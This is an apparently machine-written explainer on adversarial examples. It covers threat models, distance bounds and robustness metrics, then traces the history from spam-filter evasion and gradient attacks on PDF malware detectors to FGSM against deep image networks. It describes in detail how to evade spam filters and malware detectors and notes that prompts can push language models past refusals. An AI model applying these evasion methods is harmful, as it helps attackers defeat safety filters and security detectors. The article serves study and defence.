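# Adversarial examples: inputs crafted to make a trained model give the output an attacker wants

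## What an adversarial example is

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has crafted to make a trained machine-learning model give a wrong or forbidden output. The attacker changes only the input, not the model. *Lecture 11* of a course on deep learning (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) shows a typical case, a photograph of a pig overlaid with noise too faint for a person to notice. An image classifier labels the result an airliner.

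Security researchers described adversarial examples in 2004, in work on spam filters. The idea now also covers messages that lead a language model to write what its developer trained it to refuse. Researchers call this a test-time attack, or evasion, because it comes after training. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, similarly defines an adversarial example as a modified test input that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave.

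### From pixels to a label

A classifier is a mathematical function that takes a list of numbers and returns a score for each possible label. For a grey image, the input numbers are the brightness of each pixel, from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The label with the highest score is the classifier's answer. Training sets the function's internal numbers, called weights. The inputs for which the two highest scores are equal form the decision boundary, and changing an input so that it crosses this boundary changes its label.

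The loss measures how badly the model's scores fit the correct label. It is near zero when the correct label is far ahead and large when another label is. Training adjusts the model's weights in small steps to lower the average loss over many examples. At each step, the computer calculates a gradient, a list of slopes that show how fast the loss would rise or fall with each weight. As Mądry and colleagues explain, an attacker can instead keep the weights θ fixed and look for a perturbation δ, a change to the input x, that makes loss(θ, x + δ, y) as large as possible, where y is the correct label. The attacker uses the input gradient, which has one slope per pixel, to work out which pixels to brighten and which to darken.

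A four-pixel image is enough to show how an adversarial example works. Suppose a classifier has two labels, cat and dog, and the cat score minus the dog score is 2a − b + 3c − 2d, where a, b, c and d are the pixels' brightness values. For the image (0.20, 0.75, 0.50, 0.40) the difference is 0.40 − 0.75 + 1.50 − 0.80 = 0.35, so the label is cat. The attacker wants the label dog, which requires a difference below zero. Since a and c have positive coefficients and b and d have negative ones, the attacker darkens the first and third pixels and brightens the other two. Changing each pixel by 0.05 gives (0.15, 0.80, 0.45, 0.45). This lowers the difference by 0.05 × (2 + 1 + 3 + 2) = 0.40, to −0.05, so the label changes to dog.

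Each pixel changed only slightly, but all four changes moved the weighted sum in the same direction. In an image with thousands of pixels, many more of these small changes add up. A deep network is more complex than a weighted sum, but it often behaves much like one over a small region of inputs, and an attacker can take many small steps, recomputing the gradient after each.

### Ordinary errors, noise and tampering

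An attacker finds an adversarial example by searching for an input that makes the model give the output they want. Such inputs may almost never occur among ordinary inputs. Ordinary errors appear without a search. A model that is right on 95% of test images makes them on the other 5%, and testing it on a fair sample of images gives a good estimate of how common they are.

Adding random noise is a less reliable way to find adversarial examples than following the gradient. In the four-pixel case, there are sixteen ways to move every pixel up or down by 0.05, and only one changes the label. With more pixels, random noise is even less likely to work, because the effects of random changes mostly cancel out. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random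 trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure.

An adversarial example works on the model exactly as the developer built it, so checks for tampering with the training data or the weights offer no protection. Other attacks change the model. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or alters training examples so that training produces different weights. An attacker with access to the finished model can also alter the weights directly, for instance by flipping bits in the computer's memory. A backdoor attack changes both the model and the input. Vassilev and colleagues describe attackers who plant a pattern, such as a white square, in the training data and later add the same pattern to an input to trigger the error.

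### The attacker's goal, knowledge and capability

Since their work on spam and malware in the 2000s, researchers have generally described an attacker by what the attacker wants, knows about the system, and can change. Biggio and Roli (2017) set out this scheme in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field.

An untargeted attack seeks any wrong output, and a targeted attack seeks one in particular. With two labels there is no difference. With a thousand, an untargeted attacker can make for the nearest stretch of decision boundary, while a targeted one has to reach the region of the chosen label, which may be much further off. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, accordingly reported results for the easiest wrong label, the hardest, and one drawn at random. Some errors are of no use to anyone: the author of a malicious program wants a detector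 to label it harmless and gains nothing from the reverse mistake. (The vocabulary is not uniform. Biggio and Roli keep "targeted" for attacks on a particular user or sample and call an attack with a chosen output "error-specific". In most later papers "targeted" refers to the output.)

The usual extremes of attacker knowledge are white-box access, where the attacker has the weights and everything else about the model, and black-box access, where the attacker sees only its answers to queries. A white-box attacker can compute the input gradient directly, and a black-box attacker who sees scores can estimate it. In the example above, raising the first pixel by 0.01 raises the difference by 0.02, so the slope is 2. Testing one pixel at a time would take too many queries, so practical versions shift all the pixels at once in random directions and average the results. If the system returns only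 a label, the attacker can still follow the decision boundary by trial and error. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that black-box attacks with more than 100,000 queries were not unusual. In 2025, Vassilev and colleagues wrote that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000.

An attacker without access to a model's internals can also train or borrow a surrogate that does the same job, craft an input against it with full white-box access, and submit that input to the target. This often works, and researchers call the effect transfer. It helps that a "black-box" attacker usually knows something about the target. Biggio and Roli point out that anyone who knows a classifier sorts animals also knows that it was trained on pictures of animals.

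Evaluators usually assume white-box access even where a real attacker would lack it. They follow Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule of cryptography from 1883 that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep a secret only if the defender can replace it easily and an attacker cannot extract it through queries. That permits a good encryption key but not a secret defence algorithm. Assuming white-box access also saves work, because a model that withstands a white-box attacker also withstands a black-box one, but not necessarily the reverse.

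What an attacker can change depends on the setting. A spammer has to keep the message readable, and a malware author has to keep the program harmful, which is possible by adding instructions that never run. For images, the standard rule is that the perturbation, or change to the picture, can be no larger than a bound written ε. Someone trying to get harmful text out of a language model has no such bound, and *Position* (2025) argues that problems of this kind are less clearly defined and harder to evaluate than small changes to images.

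### How much change is small

A bound needs a way to measure distance, and most work on images uses one of three. The L0 distance counts the pixels that differ. The L2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance: square each pixel's change, add the squares and take the root. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel. Here are two different attacks on the four-pixel cat:

| Change to (0.20, 0.75, 0.50, 0.40) | Result | L0 | L2 | L∞ | Cat minus dog |
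|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel by 0.05 | (0.15, 0.80, 0.45, 0.45) | 4 | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Third pixel by 0.15 | (0.20, 0.75, 0.35, 0.40) | 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | −0.10 |

An attacker might make a model label a picture of a cat as a dog by changing many pixels slightly or by changing one pixel a lot. An L∞ bound of 0.05 permits only the first change, and an L0 bound of one pixel permits only the second, so a claim that a model is robust means little unless it states the distance measure and the bound. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) tested defences with L∞ bounds of 8 brightness steps out of 255 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures, and 2 out of 255 on the larger photographs of ImageNet.

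Researchers want to know whether a person would still give the changed image the same label. Checking this directly would mean showing people every candidate image, and a single attack can go through thousands. Researchers instead use the distance between the original and changed images, which is instant to compute and unambiguous, and assume that a small enough change never alters the true label.

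How small a change must be depends on the images. Carlini and colleagues note that people can often still read digits from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, after noise with an L∞ size of 0.3, while 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 pictures unrecognisable. At 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into a plain grey square, and no classifier can do better than guess. A change can also measure as large when people can't see it. Shifting a detailed photograph one pixel to the left looks the same to a person but changes many pixel values, some of them by a lot. Carlini and Wagner, who built attacks for all three distances, say that none of them perfectly measures what people perceive.

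Carlini and colleagues concede that real attackers seldom keep to such bounds, but defend the bounds because a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom. That seems right, since the freer attacker can also make those small changes. However, a model that withstands small changes may still fail against the freer attacker.

An attacker has no reason to stop at the smallest change that works. Biggio and Roli call it a common misconception that adversarial examples should be changed as little as possible. The smallest change is a good measure of how sensitive a model is, but a real attacker would use all the change allowed to push the input as far past the decision boundary as possible.

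### Measuring success

Clean accuracy is the share of inputs a model classifies correctly with no attack. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under the strongest attack anyone has tried, within a stated bound. Suppose a model gets 950 of 1,000 test images right, and an attack makes it misclassify 600 of those. Clean accuracy is 95% and robust accuracy is 35%.

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the wanted output. Here it is 600 out of 950, or 63%, counting only images the model classified correctly before the attack. Some papers count differently. For language models, the rate may be measured per attempt or per forbidden request, and a request can count as a success if any one of many attempts works, so figures reported under the same name can differ widely.

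A fair test against several attacks counts an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack. If one attack fools the model on images 1 to 30 out of 100 and another fools it on images 21 to 50, accuracy is 70% under each attack alone, but 50% against an attacker who can use both.

Testing a model at a single limit on the size of the change can mislead, so Biggio and Roli recommend plotting accuracy against that limit. The curve begins at the model's accuracy on unaltered inputs, and a model that starts higher than another may lose accuracy faster as the limit grows. The curve can also show that an attack is faulty. With no limit, an attacker could replace the picture with a real photograph of something else, so an attack that never reaches 100% success must have a fault.

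### Why a failed attack proves little

Robust accuracy, as researchers usually measure it, depends on the attack used, but a defender wants to know whether any permitted change produces an error. Uesato and colleagues distinguish the true adversarial risk, which is the average over inputs of the largest loss within the bound, from the measured risk, which is the average loss at the points an attack found. For the same inputs, the measured risk can't exceed the true risk, because no attack can find a loss greater than the largest one. A weak attack can therefore only make a model look better than it is, unlike sampling error in ordinary testing, which can also make it look worse.

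A defence can appear much more robust under one attack than under another. Uesato and colleagues re-tested a published defence that removes noise from ImageNet photographs before they reach the classifier. It kept 75% accuracy under the kind of attack used in its original evaluation, but 0% under their attack.

The four-pixel classifier shows how this can happen. If its owner hides the scores and returns only the label, the output is flat almost everywhere, so an attack that follows its slope never leaves the starting point. A tester might record perfect robustness, even though the classifier still labels (0.15, 0.80, 0.45, 0.45) a dog. An attack can also fail because it took too few steps or because its code has a bug. These failures all look like a strong defence, whereas anyone can confirm a successful attack by feeding the input to the model.

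Only a proof can show that an image has no adversarial example within a given bound. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) rewrote a network as a set of linear constraints, with an on/off variable for each unit that could be either active or inactive within the bound. A solver then either finds an image within the bound that the network mislabels or proves that none exists. For one MNIST classifier and an L∞ bound of 0.1, it found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test images and proved that the rest had none. Across the networks tested, the solver also found more adversarial examples than a strong gradient attack did, so the attack had missed some that existed.

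Such proofs take a lot of computation. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that exact checks were often infeasible even for networks of modest size. Each proof also covers only one image and its near neighbours, so a new image needs its own proof.

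## 2004 to 2013: evading spam filters and malware detectors

Spammers were working around filters that learn from examples before researchers had a theory of how to do it. In *The Spammer's Compendium*, a catalogue of tricks for getting spam past filters, Graham-Cumming (2003) wrote that spammers seemed to have noticed his free email-sorting program, POPFile, and others like it, and had started to respond.

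POPFile used naive Bayes, the most popular method for spam filters at the time. The filter counts how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate mail, and gives the word a weight equal to the logarithm of the ratio of the two frequencies. A word that appears in 4% of spam and 1% of legitimate messages gets a weight of ln(4/1), or about +1.4. The filter adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks the message if the total is above a threshold. A word with the opposite frequencies has a weight of −1.4, so adding it to the message cancels the first word out. The filter is a linear classifier, like the four-pixel cat detector, with words in place of pixels.

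In a 2025 keynote, Biggio showed how to evade a small filter of this kind. His example message advertises a company's shares, and the filter blocks any message with a total above zero.

| Word | Weight | In the original? | In the altered message? |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | +2 | yes | no (now "st4rt") |
| bang | +1 | yes | no (now "b4ng") |
| portfolio | +1 | yes | yes |
| winner | +1 | yes | yes |
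| year | +1 | yes | yes |
| university | −3 | no | no |
| campus | −4 | no | yes |
| **Total** | | **+6 (spam)** | **−1 (legitimate)** |

The two misspellings take away 3 points, because the filter has no weight for the new spellings, and "campus" takes away another 4. A person can still read the advertisement.

Paul Graham, a programmer who had done much to popularise Bayesian filters, argued in 2002 that real spammers could not know a filter's weights. His reason was that the most innocent words in anyone's mail are the names of friends and the vocabulary of their work, which differ from person to person. Graham-Cumming tested ways of getting spam past the POPFile filter and presented the results at a spam conference at MIT in 2004. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) reports that adding random words to a short spam message got only 0.04% of the copies delivered. Graham-Cumming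 then put a web bug in each message, a remote image that lets the sender see when someone has opened it, and used this feedback to train a second filter on the words that had worked. After 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that would get a spam message through.

Graham-Cumming called the attack impractical, and turning off remote images stops it. But it showed that a spammer could find the words a recipient's filter treats as innocent without reading any of the recipient's mail.

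### A game between spammer and filter

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated spam filtering as a two-player game. Getting a message past the filter is worth a fixed amount to the spammer, but every change has a cost, since a heavily edited advertisement sells less. The spammer looks for the cheapest set of changes that gets the message through, and makes them only if they cost less than that amount. If the spammer can only add words and every word costs the same, the best strategy is to start with the words most indicative of legitimate mail. When costs differ, finding the cheapest set is a form of the knapsack problem, which Dalvi and colleagues solved approximately by rounding the weights.

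The filter then gets a move. Given a message that looks legitimate, it works out which spam messages a spammer would have turned into exactly this one, and adds their probabilities to the chance that the message is spam. Dalvi and colleagues tested both moves on 2,412 messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages sent to the same list. These are the results with the mildest of their three penalties for blocking legitimate mail:

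| Spammer's changes | Spam missed by ordinary filter | Spam missed by adversary-aware filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 of 481 | not reported |
| Up to 20 added words | 481 of 481 | 93 of 481 |
| Up to 20 words swapped for synonyms | 408 of 481 | 164 of 481 |

The adversary-aware filter also blocked slightly less legitimate mail. In the added-words test it blocked no legitimate messages, while the ordinary filter blocked two. If spammers always disguise their messages, a message that looks like undisguised spam is more likely to be legitimate.

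These results make the defence look stronger than it is, however, because the filter was given the spammer's costs and method, while the spammer planned against the ordinary filter without knowing it had been replaced. Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for many rounds, with the spammer learning a new model of the filter after each one. The adversary-aware filter did better than the ordinary one in every round, but the game never reached a stable state. Words that the spammer added became common in spam, so the filter stopped treating them as signs of legitimate email. The spammer dropped them until the filter treated them as legitimate again, then went back to using them.

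### Learning about a filter by querying it

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, objected that spammers rarely know a filter's weights. They assumed an attacker who has one message that the filter blocks, one that it accepts, and a test account that shows whether any new message gets through. The attacker wants to get the blocked message through by changing as few words as possible, and doesn't need a full copy of the filter to do so.

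The attacker takes a message the filter blocks and one it accepts, and turns one into the other a word at a time until the filter's answer changes. The messages just before and after that change differ by a single word. Both are often close to the decision boundary, so the attacker can use them to test other words. To disguise an advertisement with few changes, the attacker starts from the accepted message and compares it with the advertisement they would ideally send. The attacker then tries to undo one difference at a time, or to replace two with one, and keeps each edit that still gets past the filter.

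Lowd and Meek proved that the result never needs more than twice as many changes as the best possible disguise. Suppose a disguise existed with fewer than half as many changes. Its most useful change would then do more than the two least useful changes in the current message combined, so the attacker could still replace those two with that one. The number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of words. They also proved that deciding whether a given word can ever affect the filter's answer is NP-complete, which means no efficient general method is known. An attacker can therefore evade a filter efficiently even when learning everything about it would be infeasible.

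They tested the method on two linear filters trained on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. One was naive Bayes and the other was a maximum entropy filter, which sets its weights to separate the two kinds of mail as well as possible. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, the median disguise took 23 changes against naive Bayes and 10 against maximum entropy. Over half the disguises were within 17% of the minimum number of changes, and none exceeded it by more than 50%. The attack needed a median of 261,000 queries for naive Bayes and 119,000 for maximum entropy. Using only the 1,000 most common words cut these figures to 25,000 and 10,000. The medians exclude the 16% of naive Bayes runs and 28% of maximum entropy runs in which the search could not start because swapping words in the body of the message did not change the filter's answer.

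A spammer can also find one list of innocent words and add it to every message. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek measured how many added words were needed to get half of the blocked spam through. Random dictionary words hurt the spammer because so much spam already contained them. Common English words helped, but it took about 850 to 2,100 of them. Words common in ordinary English but rare in spam worked much better. If the spammer picked the right collection of English text for each filter, 112 words were enough against naive Bayes and 149 against maximum entropy. A spammer who could send test queries to the filter needed 30 words against either one.

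The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes when nobody was attacking it, but it was more vulnerable to a spammer who could find the words that counted most toward classifying a message as legitimate. The strongest such word supplied 63% of the weight needed to get a typical blocked message through, compared with 13% for naive Bayes.

Graham-Cumming reviewed this work in 2006 and concluded that such attacks were real but "either impractical or defeatable". He recommended retraining filters regularly and giving spammers no feedback. Lowd and Meek's early results also favoured frequent retraining. Cutting off feedback is harder for a public email service, because a spammer can open an account there (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, 2014).

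In 2006 spammers also began to avoid text filters altogether by sending their messages as pictures. Filter designers responded with software that read the text in the pictures. Spammers then added noise to make the text hard for software to read, so researchers trained classifiers on how the images looked instead. Image spam later declined, but it is unclear how much the classifiers contributed, since pictures also took more of the spammers' time and bandwidth.

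### A taxonomy of attacks

By 2006 there were enough different attacks to need sorting. Marco Barreno and colleagues proposed a taxonomy that year in a paper titled *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, and Biggio and Roli built their own account of attackers on it. The taxonomy asks three things about an attack:

- **Influence:** a causative attack changes the training data, while an exploratory attack changes only the inputs to a finished model.
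- **Security violation:** an integrity attack gets something harmful past the system, while an availability attack makes the system useless to its legitimate users. Later versions added privacy attacks, which extract information about the system, its data or its users.
- **Specificity:** a targeted attack aims at particular inputs or users, and an indiscriminate one at any of them.

Adding "campus" to a spam message is an exploratory integrity attack, which researchers now usually call evasion. Spam research also includes causative attacks, now called poisoning. In 2004, Stern, Mason and Shepherd put common English words into the spam used to train a filter, so that the filter would associate those words with spam. In one test, the share of blocked messages that were spam fell from 84% to 67%. Such poisoning is an availability attack because it makes people lose legitimate mail.

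Graham-Cumming tried a causative integrity attack, sending a filter 341,700 messages that each contained one made-up word, to dilute the weight of every real spam word. The filter retrained on everything it received, and its detection rate fell from 99.8% to just under 97%. It still let through only about 100 of 3,417 real spam messages.

### The belief that nonlinear models were safe

In a linear spam filter, a word pushes the score in the same direction whatever else the message contains, so a spammer can use the same list of the most effective words on every message. Before 2010, researchers tried to weaken this attack by spreading the filter's weights more evenly, which would force spammers to change more words. Many came to think nonlinear classifiers would be harder to evade.

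One popular nonlinear classifier was the support vector machine with an RBF kernel. A support vector machine looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two classes of training examples. In its linear form it gives each feature a weight. With an RBF kernel, it compares the input x with stored training examples xᵢ:

g(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) + b

Here yᵢ is +1 for a malicious example and −1 for a legitimate one, αᵢ is how much the example counts, and γ sets how quickly its influence fades with distance. The constant b shifts the total. The model classifies a file as malicious if its score is positive. Adding a feature may raise one file's score and lower another's, depending on which examples each file is near.

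In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files and then attacked it. The strongest evasion strategy they could think of let 50% of malicious files evade a linear support vector machine, but only 0.025% evade one with an RBF kernel. They said they had no rigorous explanation. According to Biggio and Roli, they guessed that the kernel's nonlinear transformation was hard to invert, which hid the useful features from an attacker.

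The comparison was unfair because the attack suited linear classifiers and was not adapted to how nonlinear ones work. An attacker also does not need to invert the transformation, because the gradient shows which small change to the current file would lower its score.

### The first gradient attack

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, turned this idea into a general method. Starting from a malicious input x⁰, the attacker looks for the input x with the lowest score g(x), subject to a limit on how far x can be from x⁰:

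minimise g(x), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

Any score below zero would evade the detector, but the attacker aims for the lowest score because a defender could catch inputs just below zero by lowering the threshold slightly.

The attack repeats a short sequence of steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the score at the current input.
2. Take a small step in the direction that lowers the score fastest.
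3. If the new input is further than d_max from the original, project it back to the edge of the permitted region. With straight-line distance and a limit of 5, for instance, a point 6 away moves straight back towards the original until it is 5 away.
4. Stop when another round would barely lower the score.

For a linear classifier, the gradient is the list of weights, so the best direction never changes. For the RBF support vector machine, differentiating the formula above gives a direction that moves the attacker's input away from nearby malicious examples and toward nearby legitimate ones. For a neural network, the chain rule gives the slope for each input feature. The method works for any classifier whose score has a usable gradient.

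It can get stuck, though. Far from all the training examples, every exponential in the RBF formula is close to zero, so the score is almost flat and there is no slope to follow. The classifier has also seen no data there, so its score in such a region may be positive or negative more or less by accident. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a second term to the quantity that the attacker minimises:

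F(x) = g(x) − (λ/n) Σ k((x − xᵢ)/h)

The sum runs over n examples that the classifier labels legitimate. The function k is large when x is close to one of them, h sets how far away an example can be and still add much to the sum, and λ sets the term's weight. The sum estimates how densely legitimate examples surround x, so this term moves the attack towards inputs that resemble them. Biggio and colleagues called it the mimicry component. It makes the attack take a less direct path, which may require more changes, but the attack is less likely to stall.

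They also considered an attacker with limited knowledge, who knows which features the detector uses and what type of classifier it is, but does not have its training data or learned weights. The attacker collects a separate set of examples, uses the detector to label them, and trains a surrogate classifier on those labels. Biggio and Roli describe this as the first experiment to show that adversarial examples transfer from one model to another.

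### From a 3 to a 7

The first demonstration in the 2013 paper used handwritten digits from MNIST. Biggio and colleagues trained a linear support vector machine on 100 images to tell 3s from 7s, then attacked a 3 that it classified correctly. They limited the total change across the image's 784 pixels to 5,000 brightness steps, an average of about 6 steps out of 255 per pixel. The attack used 10 of these steps per round for 500 rounds.

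Without the mimicry term, the score fell quickly and the classifier reliably classified the image as a 7, though it barely looked like one. Adding the term made the score fall more slowly, and the final image looked like a mixture of a 3 and a 7. The attacker could therefore succeed by making the image unlike the 3s in the training data, even if it wasn't a convincing 7.

The classifier in the paper's digit experiment was linear, although later accounts by members of the group describe this as an attack on a nonlinear classifier. The evidence about nonlinear classifiers came from PDF files.

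### Why malware is different from images

Malicious PDFs were a natural test case. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (Maiorca, Biggio and Giacinto, 2019) reports that they were the most dangerous files of their kind in real attacks from 2010 to 2014, and that they are easy to modify. A PDF consists of objects, such as pages, images and scripts, and a table of their locations. Keywords describe what the objects do. The detector that Biggio and colleagues attacked counted how often each keyword appeared.

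An attacker can make any pixel in an image brighter or darker without breaking the picture, but removing an object from a PDF may corrupt the file or disable the malicious code. Adding an object is easy because the format allows updates that append new objects and a new table to the end of the file. Biggio and colleagues therefore allowed keyword counts to go up but never down. The counts must also be whole numbers, so at each step the attacker makes the permitted change that best fits the gradient, keeping the step small enough that the score doesn't rise again.

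The attacker also has to turn the altered list of counts back into a working file. This is simple for keyword counts, where adding a comment to the file raises the count for comments. It is much harder when a detector uses features such as overlapping byte sequences, because one change to the file alters several of them at once.

The distance limit also has a different meaning here. For images, it approximates how much change a person would notice, but people don't normally look at a PDF's keyword counts. Biggio and colleagues explain that attackers have a reason to limit their changes because a larger file takes longer to send and so infects fewer machines. Researchers later evaded Windows malware detectors in a similar way, by adding content to the programs.

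### Results on PDF malware

The PDF experiment used 500 malicious files from a public collection and 500 harmless ones from the web. Biggio and colleagues split them at random into 500 training files and 500 test files, and averaged the results over five splits. Each split yielded about 100 keywords. They set each detector to raise a false alarm on 0.5% of harmless files, then measured how much malware it missed as the attacker added more keywords, up to 50.

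Adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough to evade the linear support vector machine. The attack mostly raised the count of a single keyword, "/Linearized", which appears mainly in legitimate files. The RBF version took more changes to evade, but the attacker could evade it too. The mimicry term made the attack significantly more successful against one of the RBF detectors. It made the attack less effective against the linear detector, because the attack already worked without it.

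Neural networks at first looked much more secure than either. Their scores were nearly flat around most malicious files, so the plain gradient attack stopped after a few steps. With the mimicry term to guide it, the attack evaded the networks far more often. Anyone who had run only the plain attack would have overestimated the networks' robustness, as Šrndić and Laskov had with a different attack.

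The surrogate attack was nearly as effective as the one with full knowledge, even though the attacker trained the surrogate on only 100 files, a fifth as many as the detector had. This is good evidence that hiding a detector's weights gives little protection. However, the surrogate used the same features and type of classifier as the target, so the evidence is weaker for attackers who don't know these.

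In 2014, Šrndić and Laskov used the gradient attack on PDF detectors with nonlinear classifiers and found them vulnerable, contrary to what they had supposed a year earlier.

Biggio and colleagues suggested drawing the boundary tightly around legitimate files, so that anything unfamiliar counts as malicious. An attacker would then have to imitate a legitimate file closely, which may be impossible for a file that must also carry a working attack. The researchers also suggested adding the generated attack files to the training data. They expected either defence to cause more false alarms, and did not test either one.

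### When did the field begin?

Biggio and Roli trace the study of adversarial examples to work on spam in 2004, and mention even earlier experiments in which fake fingerprints made of plastic-like material fooled identity checks. Many papers date the field to 2014, when researchers published the finding that tiny changes to images could fool deep networks. Biggio and Roli call this later date the field's primary misconception. A leading machine-learning conference held a workshop on learning in adversarial environments in 2007, and a yearly workshop on AI and security reached its tenth edition in 2017.

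The dates support Biggio and Roli, although they have an interest in dating the work before 2014 because their own 2013 paper is part of that earlier history. Spammers and researchers were crafting inputs to fool trained classifiers a decade before 2014, and the 2013 paper already described the gradient attack and the use of a surrogate model.

The deep-learning researchers independently arrived at a similar attack while trying to understand what their networks had learned. They looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter its label, and expected the object or its background to look different, but the change was almost invisible. The work on spam and malware had given no reason to expect this, because a spammer's message must still sell and a malware author's file must still run, but the changes to them don't have to be hard to see.

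## 2013 to 2017: small changes to images that fool deep networks

By 2013 deep networks were the best image classifiers available. Researchers generally assumed that a change too faint to see wouldn't affect how a network classified a familiar image, since it doesn't change what the image shows. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that this assumption was wrong. For every network they studied and every image they tried, they found a nearly identical image that the network misclassified. They called these images adversarial examples.

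### The smallest change that gives a chosen label

The attacker starts with an image x, whose pixel values run from 0 to 1, and picks a wrong label l. The aim is to find the smallest change r that makes the classifier f give that label:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and 0 ≤ x + r ≤ 1

The second condition keeps every pixel between black and white. The first is awkward, because a label jumps from one value to another and has no slope to follow. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced it with a penalty:

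minimise c|r| + loss(x + r, l) subject to 0 ≤ x + r ≤ 1

The loss is small when the network gives the wrong label l, so minimising the second term moves the image towards that label, while the first term keeps it close to the original. The constant c sets the balance. If it is too high, the image hardly changes and keeps its label, and if it is too low, the image gets the label l but changes more than it needs to. Szegedy and colleagues searched over values of c and solved each version of the problem with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation routine that uses recent gradients to estimate how the slope is changing. This would find the smallest change exactly if the loss were bowl-shaped, but a deep network's loss has many dips, so smaller changes than the one it finds may exist.

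In the best-known illustration from "Intriguing properties of neural networks", AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, labelled every altered photograph an ostrich. The photographs were chosen at random and none were discarded. Over 64 examples, the average change was 0.0065 (the square root of the mean squared pixel change), which is less than two brightness steps out of 255. The same search also worked on a network with about a billion parameters that had learned from unlabelled YouTube images. A car detector built on top of that network stopped recognising cars in altered images.

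Adversarial changes to MNIST's handwritten digits reduced accuracy far more than random noise did. Adversarial changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to 0% for both a linear classifier and a network with two hidden layers of 200 units. Random noise of size 1, about sixteen times larger, left accuracy at 51%, although people could hardly read the digits.

Szegedy and colleagues did not know why adversarial examples existed. They suggested that the examples might be like the rational numbers, which are everywhere on the number line even though a number picked at random is almost never rational. That would explain why a network could do well on a test set and still have an error next to nearly every image in it. They also calculated an upper limit on how much each of AlexNet's eight main layers could magnify a change in its input. The limits ranged from 2.75 to 11, and their product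 is nearly 800,000. A tiny change to an image could therefore have a huge effect on the output, but the actual effect may be much smaller.

### Many tiny changes in a linear model

Fooling the linear classifier on MNIST took an average change of 0.062, close to the 0.058 and 0.065 needed for the two networks with hidden layers. A model therefore did not have to be deep to be easy to fool, which hinted at a simpler explanation.

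Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the cause was linear behaviour combined with a large number of inputs. Take a linear score, the sum of each input times its weight, and let the attacker change each input by at most ε. The most damaging change moves every input by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. If there are n inputs and the weights have average size m, the score moves by

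ε × m × n

The effect grows with the number of inputs, even though the bound ε stays the same. If each input instead moves up or down by ε at random, the score typically changes by only about ε × m × √n when the weights are of similar size.

A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels and three colours, which makes 3,072 inputs. With weights of size 0.01 and ε = 8/255, or about 0.031, the aligned change moves the score by 0.031 × 0.01 × 3,072, or about 0.96. Random signs typically move it by about 0.017. If the correct label leads by 0.5, the aligned change easily overturns it, and the random change is lost in the rounding. The gap widens with the size of the image:

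| Image | Inputs | Aligned change moves the score by | Random signs move it by about | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit | 784 | 0.25 | 0.009 | 28 |
| CIFAR-10 picture | 3,072 | 0.96 | 0.017 | 55 |
| Colour photograph, 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 47 | 0.12 | 388 |

The last row exaggerates the absolute effect, because a model with more inputs usually has smaller weights. But the ratio is the square root of the number of inputs, regardless of the size of the weights.

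Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough. Designers choose components that behave linearly because they make networks easier to train. The most common component, the rectified linear unit, leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns negative inputs into zero. A network of these units computes a function made of flat pieces, and within each piece the function is exactly a weighted sum.

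### The fast gradient sign method

If a network is nearly linear around an image, one gradient should be enough to attack it. Goodfellow and colleagues called the resulting attack the fast gradient sign method:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here J is the loss, θ the network's weights, y the correct label and ∇ₓ J the input gradient. The "sign" function keeps only whether each slope in the gradient is positive or negative. The attacker computes the gradient once, then moves every pixel by exactly ε in the direction that raises the loss. The attack on the four-pixel cat used this method with ε = 0.05. For a linear classifier with two labels, no other change of at most ε per pixel raises the loss more.

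It is much cheaper than the L-BFGS search, and it worked on every kind of model Goodfellow and colleagues tried:

| Data and model | ε | Error rate | Average confidence in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, linear (softmax) classifier | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| MNIST, maxout network | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional maxout network | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

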